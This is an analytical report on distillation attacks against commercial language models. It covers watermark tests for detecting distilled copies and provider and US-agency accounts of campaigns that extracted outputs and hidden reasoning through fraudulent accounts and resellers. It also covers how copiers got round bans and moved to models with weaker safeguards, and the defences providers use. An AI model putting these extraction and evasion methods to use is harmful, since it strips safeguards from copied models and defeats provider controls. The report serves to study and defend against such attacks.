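A positive watermark test is evidence that text marked with the provider's key influenced the suspect model, but it doesn't show how the developer got that text. People post AI answers on websites and share them in public datasets, so a developer could train on marked text without using the provider's API. Chang and colleagues' test found nothing when at most 10% of the traces carried the mark, which suggests that a little stray text would not trigger it. But their training sets had only 1,900 traces, and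 none of these experiments tested a large model trained on millions of marked web pages. Records of accounts and network traffic may be better evidence of who collected the text.

Tests that don't use a planted mark have more ways to flag an innocent model, because two models can resemble each other after training on the same public data or on outputs from the same third model. Testers can address this by training control students from the same base model on the other plausible sources and checking that the test doesn't flag them. For watermarks, decoy keys partly serve the same purpose. A suspect that only shares sources with the teacher should resemble text marked with the real key about as closely as text marked with any decoy. Decoys can't rule out accidental training on text marked with the real key, however many the tester adds.

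False alarms also add up when a provider tests many models. If it tests 100 innocent models at a false-positive rate of 2%, it should expect about two false alarms and has an 87% chance of at least one. If it also tests five real copies and catches all of them, about two of its seven accusations will be wrong. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts the chance of any false alarm among the 100 to about 10%, but Chang and colleagues' test then misses between a fifth and just over half of the copies.

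Even these figures hold only if the provider's key behaves like an average one. Chang and colleagues checked 1,000 keys on clean models at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The median key flagged 4.3% of cases, but the worst flagged 23–26%, depending on the watermark. With so many keys, chance alone could produce a worst rate of about 13.5%, so some keys do seem prone to false alarms. Because a provider would use the same key to test every suspected model, it should first try that key on many models known not to be copies.

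A sound positive result could support a lawsuit or help persuade a cloud company to stop hosting the copy. It can't recover weights that others have downloaded, and by the measures used to judge the other defences, it leaves the copier with the same ability at the same cost. Detection helps the provider intervene only if someone can act against the copy's owner and the provider can access the copy to test it, which rules out copies run privately. Watermarking is possible only if the provider keeps its own model's weights private, because anyone who downloads a model can sample from it without the watermark.

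### Claude's text watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, adopted to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content. The watermark contains no information about the user, so it could not reveal which account collected the text. It is also sparser in factual passages and code, where the model has fewer acceptable choices, even though programming is one of the abilities a copier may want most.

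Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered by early December, including some released long before the announcement. On six of the older ones, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes sampling settings such as the temperature. A copier using those models might therefore avoid some of the watermark just by changing these settings. Heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation can remove it from any model's text.

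Neither document mentions distilled copies. The best evidence that Claude's watermark might expose them comes from experiments with SynthID-Text on open models. Sander and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in a student model whose weights they had. Chang and colleagues detected its three-token version in 96% of 50 student models from their answers alone, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Neither team trained students on Claude's text, so their results do not show that Claude's watermark reveals distilled copies.

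Anthropic offers a detector to regulators, researchers and some other organisations, but the detector only checks whether Claude processed a particular text. A student model's answers would carry a much fainter mark, and detecting it would probably require a test like Chang and colleagues'. That test needs fresh text marked with the real key and with decoy keys, so an outside investigator would need Anthropic's help to run it.

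## What providers and governments report from deployed systems

Only the providers hold the account and traffic records that could show who copied a model. They and the US government have published several summaries since February 2026, but little of the underlying data. Outsiders can therefore check whether the claims are consistent with each other but cannot verify them directly.

### How large the campaigns are

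In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had made over 16 million exchanges (each one request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers in September.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
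|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Moonshot's count rose almost sevenfold between the two reports, and DeepSeek's rose about eightyfold. The real growth is uncertain because Anthropic did not say what periods the February counts cover and may have become better at detecting these campaigns. Bans after the first campaigns did not end the copying, and Just Security reports that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

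The counts also overstate how much training data the companies collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already taken from Claude.

Google has described a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

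### Tracing requests to a company

Anthropic's February post gives an example of a typical copying request, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

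Limits on single accounts do little against campaigns that spread their requests across many accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Xiaomi's requests came from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day, which is no more than a programmer might send. Alibaba's traffic was more conspicuous. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 800 per account.

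To find such a campaign, a provider has to link the accounts involved. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. It then identified the companies behind the campaigns from network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

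Several kinds of evidence pointing to one company are more convincing than a network address alone. But Anthropic has not published the records, and resellers make them harder to interpret. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access through thousands of fake accounts. One service ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those from ordinary customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider could therefore identify a reseller correctly and still attribute some of its traffic to the wrong company.

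A copier may not need an account with the provider. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A provider can ban the reseller that recorded the conversations, but it can't stop the sale of transcripts that already exist.

### The campaign OpenAI disrupted

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

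At the July peak, users averaged four prompts each. Almost no rule about individual accounts could flag such low use without also flagging ordinary customers, so OpenAI had to recognise what the prompts had in common. OpenAI disrupted the activity about four weeks after it began, and has not said how much reasoning the operators obtained.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but is unsure whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. The attribution is plausible, since Anthropic separately accuses Moonshot of similar conduct, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence of a coordinated campaign.

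### The defences now in use

Providers combine several defences because copiers have found ways around each one. Providers show summaries of a model's reasoning to keep the full trace out of copiers' training data. This only partly works, since Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt useful traces from summaries of maths solutions.

Other controls protect the full reasoning trace after the model has written it. A model needs its earlier reasoning during a long task, so the provider stores the trace or returns it in encrypted form. Copiers still extracted hidden reasoning from deployed Anthropic and OpenAI models, and both companies now limit where a customer can reuse a protected trace. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning. OpenAI drops the protected reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message.

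Providers use classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, to look for attempts to extract reasoning or collect training data. Anthropic blocks the requests and bans the accounts when it is confident they belong to a copying campaign. OpenAI also checks for leaked reasoning in what its models write, including the instructions they send to other software.

Identity checks target the resellers. Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove who they are, and bans those who don't. When it links many accounts to one organisation, it tries to act against them all together. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

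Finally, companies share signs of copying so that a copier banned by one provider can't continue unnoticed at another. OpenAI sent information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing remains limited, partly because companies are unsure what competition law allows, according to people quoted in The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*.

Zhipu's behaviour shows why cooperation matters. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

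### How well the defences work, and what they cost customers

In October, Anthropic estimated that its newer methods had cut copiers' harvest of reasoning tokens by about 90 to 99%, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The company also reportedly put its false-positive rate below 0.1%.

This is the best result so far from a deployed system, but it is a company's early estimate for its own platform. Anthropic can't count extraction it doesn't detect, and the defences had reportedly not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt. The figure also measures the data taken from Claude, which may not predict how capable the resulting models are. If the number of exchanges fell by the same proportion as reasoning tokens, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still collect between 1.5 and 15 million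 exchanges. In its September report, Anthropic said its own experiments had produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

OpenAI published its own test results in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models.

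At a success rate of 0.9%, a copier who wanted a million traces would need about 111 million attempts, compared with 4.4 million at the old rate. That would cost about 25 times as much and give OpenAI far more activity to notice. This assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed. A copier who finds one reliable approach can keep using it until the provider blocks it, so the average success rate may overstate the protection.

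OpenAI also tested whether full traces are worth protecting. Students trained on exact traces for coding and defensive security did better than students trained on summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. This agrees with Anthropic's software-engineering experiment. More reinforcement learning might still narrow the gap, as it did in the maths experiments.

These defences also burden honest developers. O'Shei argues that customers who pay for reasoning tokens need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. A summary may leave out the step that would have warned them. Developers who shorten or correct a long conversation may lose the model's earlier reasoning. Those wrongly suspected by the provider have to prove their identity or lose access. If the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged,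 even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 errors in every 100 million such requests.

### What the US agencies advise

The White House accused mostly China-based groups of industrial-scale copying in April 2026, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a more detailed accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). They write that these companies have taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

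Besides better detection and more information sharing, the agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter" their responses to suspected copiers. This could avoid the main weakness of antidistillation sampling, which is that every customer gets worse text. At least one provider already does something similar. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, showed that the API adds descriptions of fake tools to some sessions.

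Altering responses in secret is riskier than banning an account, because customers may rely on subtly worse answers, whereas a banned customer knows and can appeal. The harm may also fall on people who aren't the provider's customers. When Moonshot passed its users' requests to Claude, any alteration meant for Moonshot would have reached people who thought they were using Kimi. Copiers may also notice the changes, since the agencies report that the Chinese companies check response quality to detect such defences.

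### Problems with the advisory's dates

The agencies write that DeepSeek copied twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Many of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' DeepSeek list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 |
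| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. Of the ten models that can be dated, eight came out after R1. Three of those eight came out in August or September, after the period the agencies give.

The list is poor evidence about the original R1, which became famous for its reasoning ability. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly came before R1, and neither was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with hidden reasoning traces, was available by then but is not on the list. These dates do not clear DeepSeek, though, because it updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, and it could have used the newer models for those updates.

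The entries for Moonshot have problems too. They include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone build on it. The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. Anthropic's report is the more useful of the two because it gives dates, counts and account numbers for most campaigns.

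### How much distillation explains

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The US agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation is legitimate in itself, but they object to the use of fake accounts and stolen payment details and to breaches of the terms of service.

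In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek gives most of the credit to reinforcement learning. It started from its V3 base model and rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check. An early version, R1-Zero, developed long chains of reasoning without first training on worked examples. In its replies to the journal's reviewers, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some containing AI-written text.

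Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs. But he thought DeepSeek's method probably worked without them, because other groups had reproduced enough of it. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning. It does not apply to DeepSeek's later models, for which Anthropic reports much heavier copying.

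Other researchers have questioned how much ability distillation transfers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and barely improved on tasks that the training data did not cover well. These models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the team used only distillation. Javaheri and colleagues got more from distillation by adding reinforcement learning.

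The agencies claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data. But measuring how much it helped would require training the same model with and without the copied text, and nobody has published such a comparison for any of the accused companies' main models. Distillation has probably saved them time and money, but there isn't enough public evidence to estimate how much.

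### Why safeguards do not carry over

Distillation raises a safety concern even if it does not explain most of a rival's progress. In its September report, Anthropic writes that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from Claude. The classifiers, identity checks and bans cannot transfer because they run on Anthropic's servers. Claude's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could in principle transfer to a student model, but a copier collecting answers about programming and data analysis would see few refusals and could remove those from the training data.

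Anthropic also found that distillation can improve a student's dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. Anthropic has not published the size of the effect or the details of these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. The result is still plausible, since a student that learns to plan an experiment or find faults in software can apply the same skills to harmful ends.

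If Anthropic is right, a copier could train a student model only on ordinary technical work and still make it better at the dangerous subjects a provider blocks. To prevent this harm, the provider would have to limit the bulk collection of its model's most useful answers, including those that are harmless on their own, as well as blocking dangerous questions.
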